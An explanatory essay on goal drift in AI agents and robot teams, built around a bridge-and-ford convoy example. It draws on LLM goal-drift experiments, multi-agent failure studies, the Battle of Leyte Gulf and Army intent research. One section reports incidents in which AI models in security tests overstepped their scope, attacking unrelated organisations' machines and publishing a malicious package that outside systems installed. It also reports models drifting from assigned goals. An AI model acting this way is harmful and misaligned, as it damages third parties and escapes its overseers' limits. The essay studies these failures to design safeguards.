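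*AgentAsk* (2025) gives some evidence that this kind of damage spreads. Annotators went through 824 logs from teams of language-model agents, one message at a time. The paper concludes that a single error in a message can cascade until the whole system fails, and that such cascades are a root cause of team failures.

### Agents that forget to switch back

The most direct experiments on drift concern single software agents. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had four language models manage a simulated investment fund. They used the system prompt (the standing instructions given at the start) to tell the model either to maximize profit or to minimize carbon emissions. The available stocks forced a choice between the two, so each purchase showed which goal the model was following.

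In one setting, the model was shown emails and news articles that favored the opposite goal but contained no order to change. The drift score was the drop in the share of the budget that went into stocks that fit the assigned goal, compared with a run without this pressure. A score of 0 means no drift and 1 means complete drift. When the prompt only stated the goal, models told to maximize profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and models told to minimize emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. A more forceful prompt, with the words "one and only goal", almost eliminated drift in this setting.

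Another setting is closer to nested intent. The model's goal was to cut emissions, but it first had to pursue profit as a means to that end, until the fund reached a certain value. It then had to detect when this happened, go back to buying low-emission stocks, and sell the profitable ones it had collected. This tests whether a model drops a subgoal when the reason for it no longer applies.

Three of the four models drifted substantially, and drifted more the longer they had spent on the temporary goal. GPT-4o mini was already drifting after 16 steps. Even the forceful prompt was not enough to prevent drift in these three models in this setting. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 steps of chasing profit, and drifted only slightly in what it failed to sell.

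The models were generally worse at selling the old stocks than at buying the right new ones, even though they were instructed to sell. Claude 3.5 Haiku's purchases were almost entirely correct, but it kept more and more of the stocks it should have sold. In the bridge example, a robot might similarly accept a new task at the ford but never release the radio channel it had reserved for watching the road. An operator who checked only the robot's new actions would not notice the problem.

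Arike and his co-authors then tested what caused the drift. When they replaced the profit-seeking phase with a meaningless message of the same length, most of the drift went away, so distance from the original instructions could not explain much of it. When they replaced the model's earlier replies with nonsense, drift increased with the number of nonsense replies. This suggests that the models were copying the pattern of their own past behavior. Most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant, and the researchers call this evidence only suggestive. If they are right, sixty log entries of "road clear, holding position" would make a model more likely to write the same entry again.

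Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiments with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under pressure from emails and news, all the newer models showed practically no drift over 30 steps. But when each model took over a fund that GPT-4o mini had already mismanaged for 30 steps, several continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the original goal.

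The longer version of the goal-switching test was even harder. GPT-4o mini spent 32 steps on the temporary goal and 10 more after it should have switched, before another model took over. GPT-5.1 was the only model that consistently got back to zero drift within 10 steps. Most of the others recognized the right goal and invested new money toward it, but kept the old stocks.

This matters for machine teams because robots relieve one another. If a new robot takes over the drone's post and its language model reads the drone's log, it may adopt the drone's mistakes. Giving the replacement a better model doesn't reliably solve the problem, and neither does choosing a model that is good at obeying its system prompt over a user's contradictory message. Qwen3-235B came third on a direct test of this ability and still drifted in several settings.

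Laboratories have released much stronger models since all these experiments, so the scores show how drift can happen but not how much to expect today. The experiments also mostly measure adherence to a written goal, which can differ from the purpose behind it. Menon and colleagues ran a second test in a simulated emergency room, where they instructed the model to put insured patients first and pressured it to treat the sickest first. A model that gave in would count as drifting, but it might better serve a hospital that wanted to save lives. (The results differed considerably from those of the fund test, and each experiment had only five runs.) The goal-switching test avoids this problem because its instructions include both levels and the relation between them.

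### What goes wrong in teams of agents

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1,600 records of whole teams of language-model agents working in seven popular frameworks on jobs such as coding and mathematics. Experts first analysed 150 records closely and agreed on 14 kinds of failure, with an agreement score of 0.88 out of 1. A language model then labelled the full collection.

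Problems with system design made up 44.2 percent of the failures, misalignment between agents (agents working at cross purposes) 32.3 percent, and poor checking of the result 23.5 percent. The kinds of failure closest to drift made up fairly small shares, with 7.4 percent for "task derailment", in which an agent wanders from its task, and 11.8 percent for disobeying the task specification.

Drift may cause more than 7.4 percent of failures, because an agent that completes a pointless task perfectly has neither wandered from the task nor disobeyed it. Such a case might be counted under poor checking, or not at all. The percentages are also shares of the failures found, so they don't measure the chance that a team will fail.

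*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same categories to agents that carry out investigations. Accepting a wrong result as correct most clearly separated failed runs from successful ones. With Gemini 3 Flash, this happened in 66 percent of failed runs and 14 percent of successful ones.

A later paper, *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026), found the 14 categories too narrow. It sorted failures into its own categories, and 63 percent of those from the software site GitHub and 67 percent of those from published studies fell into categories with no counterpart in the earlier list. But the earlier list makes finer distinctions about coordination between agents, which matters most here.

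*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) offers the most useful correction for robots, as it covers agents that each keep their own private information. Three of the failure categories (losing the conversation history, restarting the conversation and repeating steps) assume that the agents share one process, and the paper finds that these failures don't arise when each agent holds its own context. Others become more pronounced, such as relying on a teammate's confirmation that nobody has checked. Robots at opposite ends of a bridge are much more like these agents than like a coding team with a shared workspace.

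### Tests that reached real companies

In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real organizations' systems during security tests. It had disclosed three of them in July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each test, a model had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a piece of secret text called a flag. According to its instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

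One incident closely resembles the collapse of the bridge. Partway through the test, the target machine shut down automatically because its operators had set it to run for only 24 hours. This removed the reason for the model's work, but the model went looking for the target. It concluded that the internet it had reached was a replica and attacked neighbouring machines, which it described as belonging to other contestants but which belonged to unrelated organizations. It eventually recognized a real company's name and stopped.

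Anthropic reran the model from various points in the record. When restarted just before the point where it had originally stopped, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of reruns. But when researchers added an instruction that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, it quit every time within four turns of finding the target dead, which made the task impossible.

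In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. When the researchers later showed separate copies of the model its observations one at a time, the copies labelled 79 percent of them as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's written reasoning clearly identified such signs for about 1 percent of its actions. The model misjudged its situation even though it had most of the evidence it needed.

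The researchers also inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope:

| Model turns between the reminder and the action | Reruns in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model's own recent activity overrides the instruction. This fits the pattern-copying that Arike et al. suspected, although the two studies tested very different models and tasks. It suggests that a purpose loaded into a machine team at 16:00 may have little influence by 17:30 unless the software repeats it to the model at each decision.

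Anthropic doesn't call any of this drift. It describes the faults as recklessness and biased reasoning, and found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide anything. The incidents still fit the definition, because a machine can drift by pursuing a narrow goal even if it has no rival one. The testers wanted the flag only as a way to measure what the models could do without harming anyone, and the models kept pursuing it in ways that defeated that purpose.

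The four incidents were rare. They involved seven runs in all, and Anthropic searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious. The models had been instructed to attack something and were running without their normal safeguards. In a simulated version of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30 percent. Anthropic is cautious about how well these figures predict behavior outside a simulation.

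### Halsey at Leyte Gulf

People also drift from the purpose when they replan, and historians still argue about one famous case. In October 1944, American troops landed on Leyte, an island in the Philippines. Vice Admiral Thomas Kinkaid's Seventh Fleet carried and directly supported them. Admiral William Halsey's Third Fleet, which had the fast aircraft carriers and newest battleships, covered the operation from farther out.

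The Japanese sent battleships under Vice Admiral Takeo Kurita through the San Bernardino Strait towards the landing area. They used a second force under Vice Admiral Jisaburo Ozawa, with four carriers and few aircraft, as a decoy. On 24 October Halsey's planes battered Kurita's ships, which turned back at about 16:00. Ozawa's carriers came into view 40 minutes later. During the night Halsey took his whole available force north after them and left the strait unguarded.

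Kurita had already turned round again. The next morning his battleships met a small group of American escort carriers and destroyers off the island of Samar. The Americans fought well enough that Kurita withdrew. They won the wider battle decisively, but the landing had come close to disaster.

Halsey's orders help explain why he chased the wrong ships. According to *Halsey at Leyte Gulf*, a U.S. Army staff college thesis (Coleman, 2006), his superior, Admiral Chester Nimitz, told him to cover and support the forces at Leyte and to destroy enemy forces threatening the area. In a separate paragraph, Nimitz added that if there was a chance to destroy a major part of the enemy fleet, "such destruction becomes the primary task". Halsey wrote to Nimitz beforehand that he regarded destroying the fleet as his main job, and there is no record that Nimitz objected. Nimitz wrote back in early October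 that Halsey was always free to make local decisions.

Halsey's defenders can therefore say that he did what his orders put first. According to Osprey Publishing, a military history publisher, naval doctrine also supported his decision, since the Navy expected the carriers and battleships to fight together. Coleman thinks that Halsey was wrong to take the bait but that the command structure mattered more. Halsey answered to Nimitz, Kinkaid answered to General Douglas MacArthur, and no one below the president had authority over both Nimitz and MacArthur. Another thesis, *Tarnished Victory*, also blames the divided command. So did Halsey, in a passage of his autobiography quoted in Citizendium's *Battle of Leyte Gulf*.

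Halsey's critics reply that the fleet was there to protect a landing. They often compare him with Admiral Raymond Spruance, who faced a similar choice off Saipan that June and stayed near the troops. Spruance's caution let most of the Japanese carriers escape, and Ozawa later used some of them as bait at Leyte. But Spruance commanded the whole operation, including the landing, while Halsey commanded only a supporting fleet.

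The two admirals at Leyte also had different understandings of whether the strait was guarded. According to Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Battle of Leyte Gulf in Detail*, Halsey sent out a contingency plan saying that a group of battleships, Task Force 34, "will be formed" to block it. Kinkaid's staff intercepted the message and took it to mean that the ships would be on guard. Nimitz made the same mistake. Halsey later explained by voice radio that the force would form only when he ordered it, but Kinkaid's fleet didn't hear the transmission.

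Whether Halsey drifted depends on what we take *G* to be. If it is the destruction of the Japanese fleet, he served it well, since American forces sank all four carriers. But he put the landing at risk despite evidence of the danger, which counts against him if *G* is the landing's safety. Scout planes had reported that evening that Kurita was heading for the strait again, and several officers suspected that the carriers were a decoy. The orders gave Halsey good reason to go north, but not to leave Kinkaid with the wrong idea about the strait. According to the Navy's account, by the time the scouts reported, Task Force 34 could no longer have reached the strait before Kurita came through, so a clear warning was the most useful thing Halsey could still have sent.

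The sentence about the "primary task" would be dangerous in a machine team's record because a planner would apply it exactly as written. It puts a subgoal above the purpose whenever an opportunity arises, without specifying what must stay protected in the meantime.

### From software agents to robots

None of these experiments used robots, so their percentages don't apply to machine teams, though some of the mechanisms probably do, depending on what kind of software does the replanning.

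If a language model does the replanning, the risk of copying old patterns or losing a clause in a summary should carry over almost unchanged, because the model still works from text. A bridge watch could be a harder test than the investment fund. A drone that reconsiders its plan every minute between 16:00 and 18:00 makes 120 decisions, almost twice as many steps as the longest temporary phase in Arike et al. However, the drone will receive few messages urging it to adopt a different goal.

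A conventional planner can still pursue an expired subgoal, maximize a proxy or break a condition its neighbour relies on, even though it doesn't imitate its own log. Tambe's simulated helicopters used no language models, yet they kept waiting for a scout that had crashed. The relay calculation applies to any robot that scores its own task.

Robots are likely to be worse than software agents at maintaining a shared understanding of the situation. The models in the investment fund received accurate stock data at every step, but a drone has to work out from a camera image whether a bridge is still standing, and its teammate may be behind a ridge. Robots also can't undo a bad choice as easily. A fund can sell badly chosen stocks in the next quarter, but a wheeled robot that has driven 6 km to the ford may not have enough battery to come back.

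## Setting what a machine may change and when it must ask

A robot can't always undo a bad move, so its operator should decide before launch which parts of the plan it may change without permission. The robot needs a procedure for finding useful changes and a separate rule for which of them it may make, since even the right change may be outside its authority.

### Five steps when a task fails

A machine should run the procedure when its task fails (the drone can't see the road) or loses its point (the road leads to a missing bridge):

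1. Check whether the purpose one level up is still open. It is open if nobody has achieved it yet, somebody still can, and it still serves an open purpose above it.
2. If it is closed, go up the task tree until you reach an open purpose. If there isn't one, stop and report.
3. Repair the plan below that level and leave the rest alone.
4. Check the conditions that neighbouring units depend on. If the repair breaks one, look for another repair.
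5. Compare the repair with the machine's authority. Either make the change and report it, or ask first.

The last test in step 1 is easy to forget. If a helicopter took water and medicine to the town at 16:00, the convoy could still cross by 18:00, but it would no longer need to.

Most faults need only a small repair. For example, if fog hides the north road, the company can still achieve its purpose, and the drone can fly lower.

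A bridge collapse would require a bigger change. Suppose it happens at 16:30. The drone is over the north approach, where the convoy will arrive, the wheeled robot is on the south bank, and the spare robot is out of action. The wheeled robot would need 45 minutes to reach the ford and 15 minutes to test it.

**Step 1.** The convoy is due at the bridge at 17:45 and can't reach the ford before about 18:10. The company's purpose, P1 in the record, is closed.

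**Step 2.** The battalion's purpose, P2, is to supply the town before nightfall, which the battalion has set at 19:30. If the last truck is through the ford at 18:20 and the drive to the town takes 40 minutes, the convoy arrives at 19:00, 30 minutes before the deadline, so P2 is open.

**Step 3.** The wheeled robot should test the ford (task B1 in the record), and the drone should stay where it is to meet the convoy. The drone now has a new reason to stay, so the software also has to change the drone's "in order to" entry from P1 to P2. Otherwise the drone might leave because P1 is closed.

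**Step 4.** The convoy no longer needs anyone to watch the south road, but it needs the result of the test. Trees block the wheeled robot's radio, so the drone has to climb to relay the robot's messages. From higher up, the drone sees less detail on the north road but can still spot a fallen tree.

**Step 5.** The record allows B1 only on the company's order, so the wheeled robot has to ask. It has time to ask, because it can leave as late as 16:45 and still have the result ready when the convoy reaches the bridge.

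### Monitoring the reasons for the plan

The procedure is useless if nothing triggers it. Ordinary monitoring checks whether the current action is working and whether the next one can start. The drone has a good view of the road, so it would pass both checks all evening without triggering the procedure.

Veloso, Pollack and Cox (1998), in *Rationale-Based Monitoring for Planning in Dynamic Environments*, proposed monitoring the reasons for a plan as well as its steps, and built the method into a planner called Prodigy. A robot can't track everything that changes, so it concentrates on the facts behind the planner's decisions, including facts about options the planner found but did not pursue.

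One monitor would check assumption A1, that the bridge can carry a loaded truck. Another would check the rejected route, which crosses at the ford. If army engineers tested the ford at noon and found it passable, the monitor would report a second crossing to the planner while the bridge was still standing.

A hierarchical task network can include this kind of reason as a constraint. In the notation used by de Silva (2018), in *HTN Acting*, a constraint (*n*, *l*, *n′*) requires the fact *l* to stay true between task *n* and task *n′*. In an example about a Mars rover, a radio connection has to last from the moment the rover opens it until the rover closes it. For the bridge, the constraint would be:

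(start watching, *the bridge can carry a loaded truck*, the last truck crosses)

A monitor also needs a sensor. The two robots are watching roads on opposite banks, and both could miss the collapse of the span between them. If the drone checks the bridge every ten minutes, it could detect the collapse ten minutes late, leaving only five of the 15 minutes available for asking. Checking every three minutes would be safer.

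### Repairing the plan or starting again

Once the software has found the right level, it can adapt the existing plan or make a new one from scratch. Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006), in *Plan Stability*, compared the two approaches. They measured how far a new plan π′ departs from the old plan π by counting the actions that appear in only one of them:

$$D(\pi, \pi') = |\pi \setminus \pi'| + |\pi' \setminus \pi|.$$

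At 16:30 the robots have three actions left: the drone watches the north and keeps a radio link to the convoy, and the wheeled robot watches the south. The repair drops the southern watch and adds three actions (climb, drive to the ford, test it), so *D* is 4. A planner starting from scratch might swap the robots' jobs, dropping all three actions and adding four, so *D* would be 7. The convoy's drivers expect to hear from the drone, and a swap would mean more to explain over a bad radio link.

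Fox and her co-authors argue that stability is valuable in itself. They built a repair method on the LPG planner and found that it kept plans more stable than replanning did and could also produce them faster.

But the software should use stability only to choose between repairs that serve the open purpose. Stability is a poor basis for choosing which level to repair, because the most stable response to the collapse is to change nothing, which gives a *D* of 0 and leaves both robots watching useless roads.

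In De Silva's "HTN acting", the software chooses a method and starts on it before working out the whole plan. It keeps the methods it didn't choose as alternatives for each task, which makes repair easier. If a task becomes blocked, the software can replace it with an alternative.

The Mars rover shows how this can go wrong. Its task is to pass on data from a soil analysis and, if possible, the soil sample too. It can drive to the lander and deliver both or, if its battery is low, send the data by radio. Suppose it decides to drive but first processes some pictures, which uses half its charge. It can no longer drive, and the alternative method of navigating also needs a good battery. One level up, the radio method now applies, so the rover sends the data and completes its task, but the sample stays on board, and the rover may later discard it to make room for others. If the scientists mainly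 wanted the soil, this repair has defeated their purpose.

Looking ahead can guarantee that a plan will work if every action succeeds and nothing interferes. Acting immediately is faster but gives up that guarantee. De Silva cites earlier work in which a planner called JSHOP became as responsive to change as an industrial-strength agent system once it started each method as soon as it was chosen. The drone can safely choose a viewpoint without looking ahead, because it can easily move again. The wheeled robot should look ahead before an hour-long trip to the ford.

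### Letting a machine revise its goals

In plan repair, an agent looks for another way to achieve its goal. In goal reasoning, it may also drop the goal or adopt a new one. In a common version of goal reasoning, the agent compares what it observes with what it expected, looks for an explanation of any difference, forms a goal in response and decides how urgent that goal is. A wrong explanation can lead to the wrong goal. For example, if fog hides a bridge from the drone and the agent concludes that the bridge is gone, it may send a robot to test the ford unnecessarily.

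The 2026 system by Rizzo and colleagues derives its new goals from a higher objective, which is right for nested intent. A robot at the bridge could adopt "the ford is tested" as a goal because it serves P2, but it could not replace P2 with an easier goal.

### Setting the level of control

A machine's authority can be much narrower than its abilities. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which can carry out a whole mission by themselves. But according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator must make the final decision to engage a target.

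The U.S. Army manual's argument for tighter control of river crossings applies to only part of the robots' day. They spend most of the day waiting, so their authority can change with the phase of the operation. Until 17:45 the drone can choose its own viewpoint, because few people depend on exactly where it is. From 17:45 to 17:55 a truck crosses every minute, and neither robot should move without asking. If the bridge has collapsed, the robots can have more freedom until the trucks reach the ford, and less while the trucks cross.

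The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, has a useful rule for step 5. It requires autonomous weapons to complete engagements within a time, an area and other limits consistent with the intentions of the commander and operator. A weapon that can't do so must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing. The directive excludes unarmed platforms, so it doesn't cover the machine team, but an operator could apply the same idea by giving each robot a time window and an area, and having it stop or ask when it reaches either limit.

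The rule on stopping is harder to copy because a weapon that stops engaging usually does less harm, whereas a robot that stops at the bridge may leave a town without water. Even for weapons, the Department of Defense defines minimizing failure as reducing the risk of unintended engagements to an acceptable level while meeting the mission's objectives. Its directive states that this does not mean never engaging.

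On 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. The update was still pending when Just Security wrote about it in July, so anyone copying the 2023 rule should check for a newer text.

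Congress may also put some of this into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defense bill that a Senate committee finished in June. The bill would require autonomous weapons to allow human supervision, with a way to intervene or terminate and a fail-safe that enables manual control. It would also create a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. Operators of unarmed robots would benefit from keeping the same records.

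### Working out when to ask

Let *p* be the chance that a change is wrong, *L* the loss if it is, and *W* the cost of waiting for an answer. If the company would catch every mistake, the robot should ask when

$$pL > W$$

and act when *pL* is smaller than *W*.

Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that the wheeled robot shouldn't go to the ford, perhaps because the company needs it to keep cars off the broken bridge. If a wrong trip means a loss of 10, the expected loss from going without asking is 0.2 × 10 = 2. The robot should ask if waiting for an answer means a loss of 1, and go without asking if waiting means a loss of 6.

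Until 16:45, waiting for an answer does almost no harm, so the robot should ask even if it is almost certain what the answer will be. After that, each minute it waits is another minute that the convoy may spend at a broken bridge without knowing whether it can use the ford.

The company may also miss some mistakes. If it catches a share *c* of them, asking is worthwhile only when *cpL* > *W*. With *c* at 0.4, asking reduces the expected loss by 0.8, which is less than the loss of 1 from the delay. If a tired operator approves every request, *c* is zero and asking only slows the robots down.

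The least reliable number is probably *p*, because a robot that has misread the situation will often misjudge its chance of being wrong. If the true chance is 0.2 and the robot estimates 0.05, it calculates an expected loss of 0.5 and acts when it should ask.

The operator should therefore do these calculations before launch and load the results as rules. For the bridge, the rules might be:

| Change | The company answers | Nobody answers |
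|---|---|---|
| Choosing a new route or viewpoint that breaks no neighbour's condition | Act, then report | Act and keep a log |
| Swapping tasks between the two robots | Act once both have confirmed, then report | Act once both have confirmed |
| Testing the ford after the bridge fails | Ask | Go at 16:45 |
| Leaving the bridge for any other reason | Ask | Stay |
| Sending a truck into an untested ford | Never | Never |

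The first two rows apply except during the ten minutes when the trucks are crossing. The third row requires changing the record, which currently allows B1 only on the company's order. The new entry could be: "On the company's order, or from 16:45 if the bridge has failed and the company has not acknowledged a request, measure the depth and check the riverbed at the ford, in order to achieve P2."

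### When the link goes down

Many drones respond to a lost link by flying home, landing or hovering. These defaults mainly protect the drone and the people below it. At the bridge, flying home would remove the robot that is supposed to meet the convoy. The operator should replace the default with a schedule that fits the mission:

1. For the first two minutes, continue the current task and keep sending the request.
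2. After that, try to restore contact, for example by climbing, provided this breaks no neighbour's condition.
3. At 16:45, if the bridge has failed and the company has not acknowledged the request, send the wheeled robot to the ford.
4. When contact returns, report every change before taking new orders.

The two-minute delay prevents a brief interruption from changing the plan. In the earlier drift example, a link that dropped for only a minute sent both robots to the ford.

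If the company has replied "received, wait", the wheeled robot should stay put after 16:45. Someone with a wider view of the operation has taken over the decision and may know that another unit is already at the ford.

An order can also be out of date when it arrives. Suppose the company sends an order at 16:28 to keep watching the south approach, and it reaches the wheeled robot at 16:50, when the robot is already driving to the ford. The company wrote the order before the bridge fell. If every order carries the time it was sent, the robot can detect that this one predates the collapse, report the collapse and ask whether the order still stands. It should stop while it asks, since the link is working again and a minute's delay does little harm.

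### Changes to forbid outright

Some changes, such as sending a truck into an untested ford, should stay forbidden even if the calculation favors them. Suppose losing a truck and its crew counts as a loss of 1,000 and waiting counts as a loss of 6. Under the formula, the truck could cross if the chance of losing them were below 0.6 percent. Nobody can estimate the risk of crossing a flooded river that precisely. If the robot calculates 0.5 percent and the true risk is 5 percent, the expected loss from crossing is 50 instead of 5.

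A robot also shouldn't change the purposes, their order of priority or the hard constraints. These determine the costs in the calculation, so a robot that could change them could justify almost any action. For the same reason, it shouldn't extend its own authority or a teammate's.

The drone also should not disable its radio, its log or the operator's stop command, because the company could not then correct the drone's other mistakes. If the drone needs to save power, it can listen for one minute in every five, on a timetable the company knows.

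If a language model does the planning, these limits shouldn't be only in its prompt, because a reminder can soon lose its effect, as it did in Anthropic's reruns. Separate software should check every command before it reaches the motors or the radio.

Stopping must also count as an acceptable result. Permission to stop without penalty was enough to make Anthropic's model give up on a dead target, so a robot at the bridge should be able to report "no useful task left" without its software scoring the report as a failure.

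### Whether the limits defeat the purpose of intent

An officer could object that these rules bring back the detailed orders that commander's intent was supposed to replace. In the German practice described by the U.S. Army manual, leaders had to adapt to the situation as they saw it, even if this violated earlier directives. A robot that may leave without an order only after 16:45, and only for the ford, has much less freedom to act.

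This is a good objection to rules about method. If the operator also fixed the wheeled robot's route, speed and exact point of entry into the river, a single fallen tree could end the trip. The Army's 1905 regulations, which the manual quotes, recommend that an order contain everything "beyond the independent authority of the subordinate, but nothing more". The strictest limits at the bridge concern the safety of the trucks and the company's ability to call the robots back. The robot can still choose its own route to the ford and decide where to measure.

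Firm limits can also make a commander willing to delegate more. The company can let the wheeled robot leave without an order partly because it knows no truck will enter the water until the test is finished. A company commander might give a trusted lieutenant the same freedom without the rule, but doesn't yet have grounds to trust a new machine team that much.

Even sensible limits will sometimes stop a robot from taking a reasonable action. Suppose the robot's depth sensor fails, and then it sees a loaded farm truck drive safely through the ford. A lieutenant might wave the convoy across, but the robot isn't allowed to. It can show the video to the convoy's leader, who can decide on the spot, provided the company has delegated that authority. The operator should arrange the delegation before launch, because the convoy's leader may be the only person the robots can still reach.

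Operators can relax the rules as they gather evidence. If the company has reviewed 50 requests of one kind and found only two wrong, a rough estimate of *p* is 0.04. With *L* at 10, the expected loss is 0.4, which is less than the loss of 1 from the delay, so asking is no longer worthwhile. But those requests should include some made in bad weather and some made over failing radio links, because requests made in calm conditions are poor evidence of what the robots will do in a flood.

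## Testing whether the team serves the purpose or only the task

An operator can count how often the company approves the robots' requests, but the count covers only the kinds of request the robots have already made. A proper test presents the team with a surprise that its orders don't cover, then checks whether the town got its water. The best model is an experiment an Army officer ran on human company commanders in the 1990s.

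### Perfect performance and no effect

American doctrine has two kinds of measure for this. A measure of performance is an indicator of what friendly forces did, used to judge whether they accomplished their task. A measure of effectiveness is an indicator of the situation, and staffs compare readings of it over time to see whether conditions are moving towards what the commander wants.

For the machine team, the measure of performance could be the share of time from 16:00 to 17:55 during which robots watch both approaches. The team needs a separate measure of effectiveness for each higher purpose: the number of trucks across the river by 18:00 for the company, and the share of supplies in the town by 19:30 for the battalion. Suppose the bridge collapses at 16:30 and nobody else can test the ford:

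| What happens | Both approaches watched | Trucks across by 18:00 | Supplies in the town by 19:30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge stands and the robots watch | 100% | 10 of 10 | 100% |
| The bridge fails and the robots keep watching | 100% | 0 of 10 | 0% |
| The bridge fails and the wheeled robot leaves for the ford at 16:45 | 39% | 0 of 10 | 100% |

The robots in the second row do their task perfectly but achieve nothing. The middle column is also misleading, because the useless team and the useful one both score zero in it. A tester who measured effectiveness only one level up would prefer the useless team, since it at least watched the roads.

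A measure of effectiveness also reflects events the robots had no part in. A team that did nothing scores 100 percent if a helicopter brings the supplies at 16:00, and an excellent team scores zero if the river is too deep at the ford. One good or bad result is therefore weak evidence of how well a team performed. Testers have to run different teams through the same events and look at their choices as well as the results.

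### Thirty-two surprises

In *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence*, Shattuck reports how often company commanders did what their battalion commander wanted when they met a surprise. Four active-duty battalions took part: two tank, one mechanized infantry and one ground cavalry. The four company commanders in each battalion thought they were only practising writing orders.

Each battalion commander received a brigade order to defend a sector and be ready to counterattack. He and his staff had a week to write the battalion's order, including a statement of intent. The company commanders then had a week to write their own orders, which they briefed back to him.

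An investigator read all the orders and wrote two situation reports for each battalion. In one, something blocked the companies from completing their mission, but they could still achieve the battalion commander's larger objectives. In the other, the companies had finished their mission easily and had to decide what to do next. The intent statement contained enough information to work out how to respond to both situations.

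Before any of the company commanders saw the reports, the battalion commander said what he expected each of them to do. They then gave their answers, and he judged whether these matched his intent. Sixteen company commanders each received two reports, for a total of 32 episodes.

The battalion commanders accepted 17 of the 32 answers, or 53 percent. But in three of those, the company commander had misread the situation and only happened to reach the right answer. Three more differed substantially from what the battalion commander had said he wanted, and he accepted them because the subordinate was "thinking along the right lines". Without these six, 11 of the 32 answers matched, or 34 percent.

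The successful company commanders first worked out where the friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the procedures and the intent statement in the battalion's order, and they recognized that they had to coordinate with neighbouring units before acting.

The unsuccessful commanders generally didn't mention the intent statement. Some waited for more information before acting, and some overlooked facts in the report. One wanted to move his company when there wasn't time, so the enemy would have caught it on the flank. Others stuck to their assigned mission even though something had happened nearby that put the larger operation at risk, much as a machine team might keep watching a road after the bridge it leads to is gone. Sometimes the two commanders defined a word such as "delay" differently.

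The company commanders had served under their battalion commanders for between a week and 21 months, and the length of that time had no apparent link to their success.

The experiment is small, so it would be unwise to quote "a third" as the rate at which officers understand their commanders. If the 32 episodes were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the strict figure would run from about 20 to 52 percent. They weren't, because each company commander answered twice, and all eight answers in a battalion depended on one order and one judge. A correlation of just 0.1 between answers from the same battalion would reduce the 32 episodes to the equivalent of about 19 independent ones and widen the interval to roughly 17 to 57 percent.

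The design has two larger gaps. Every company commander's order included an intent statement, so we can't tell from the results how much the statement helped. The only standard was the battalion commander's opinion, so a subordinate who thought of something better than his commander did would count as a failure.

### A later study of shared intent

Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani (2014), in *Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion*, tried to raise the rate of agreement. They distinguish explicit intent, which is the wording of the order, from implicit intent, which is everything the commander expects but doesn't write down, so two commanders could issue identical statements and want different things.

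Their tool is a folding card that fits in a trouser pocket. The leader sketches a scenario, asks a series of "what if" questions, and discusses the answers and the reasoning behind them. In early interviews, many commanders tended to ask one "what if" after another without discussing why an answer did or didn't fit their intent, so the card includes a reminder to take one at a time.

In a test of the method, 49 teams totaling 166 soldiers answered a questionnaire, spent 45 to 75 minutes discussing a tactical scenario and a social one, and answered again. The match between the leaders' and subordinates' answers rose by a statistically significant amount, and 70 percent of participants said they had learned something about the leader's intent.

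I would be cautious about this result, a reader might say, and with reason: there was no control group.

An hour's conversation on almost any subject, or answering the same kind of questionnaire twice, might also have brought the answers closer together. The study compared written answers, so it doesn't show that the soldiers would have acted better when a plan failed. But a machine team has the implicit intent that Orvis and colleagues describe only if somebody supplies it.

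### The same test for a machine team

Shattuck's design needs few changes for robots, and machines remove some of its weaknesses because testers can run the same team again with a different order. For the bridge, the procedure would be:

1. **Prepare three versions of the record.** As in the test suggested earlier for language models, these contain the tasks alone, the tasks with the company's purpose, and the tasks with both purposes. The robots, maps, software and permissions stay the same.
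2. **Write the two surprise reports.** In the "blocked" report, the bridge collapses at 16:30. In the "finished early" report, the last truck is across by 17:00, but at 17:05 the convoy radios that a fallen tree has stopped it 3 km beyond the river.
3. **Add some false alarms.** For example, fog hides the bridge, which is still standing.
4. **Record the commander's answer.** Before any robot moves, the commander says what the team should do in each case and why, which other answers would be acceptable, and which would not.
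5. **Cut the link to the company and run every version.** With the link up, the company could supply the missing purpose itself.
6. **Score the match and the outcome separately.** The person judging the match shouldn't know which version of the record the team had.

The "finished early" report is easy to leave out because nothing has gone wrong with the task. A team that knows only its tasks can stop at that point, and so can one that knows the company's purpose, since every truck is over the river before 18:00. Only the battalion's purpose gives the drone a reason to look for a way round the tree.

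The team must not already have a rule for the surprise. Under the rules in the previous section, the wheeled robot goes to the ford at 16:45 if the bridge has failed and nobody answers. With that rule loaded, a robot with no information about the town would still go, and all three versions would score the same. For the test, the operator should delete the rule but leave the ford on the map and allow the robots to leave the bridge when they can't reach the company.

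The false alarms test for the opposite mistake. A team that rushes to the ford whenever anything happens would do very well in the collapse but abandon the convoy on an ordinary foggy day.

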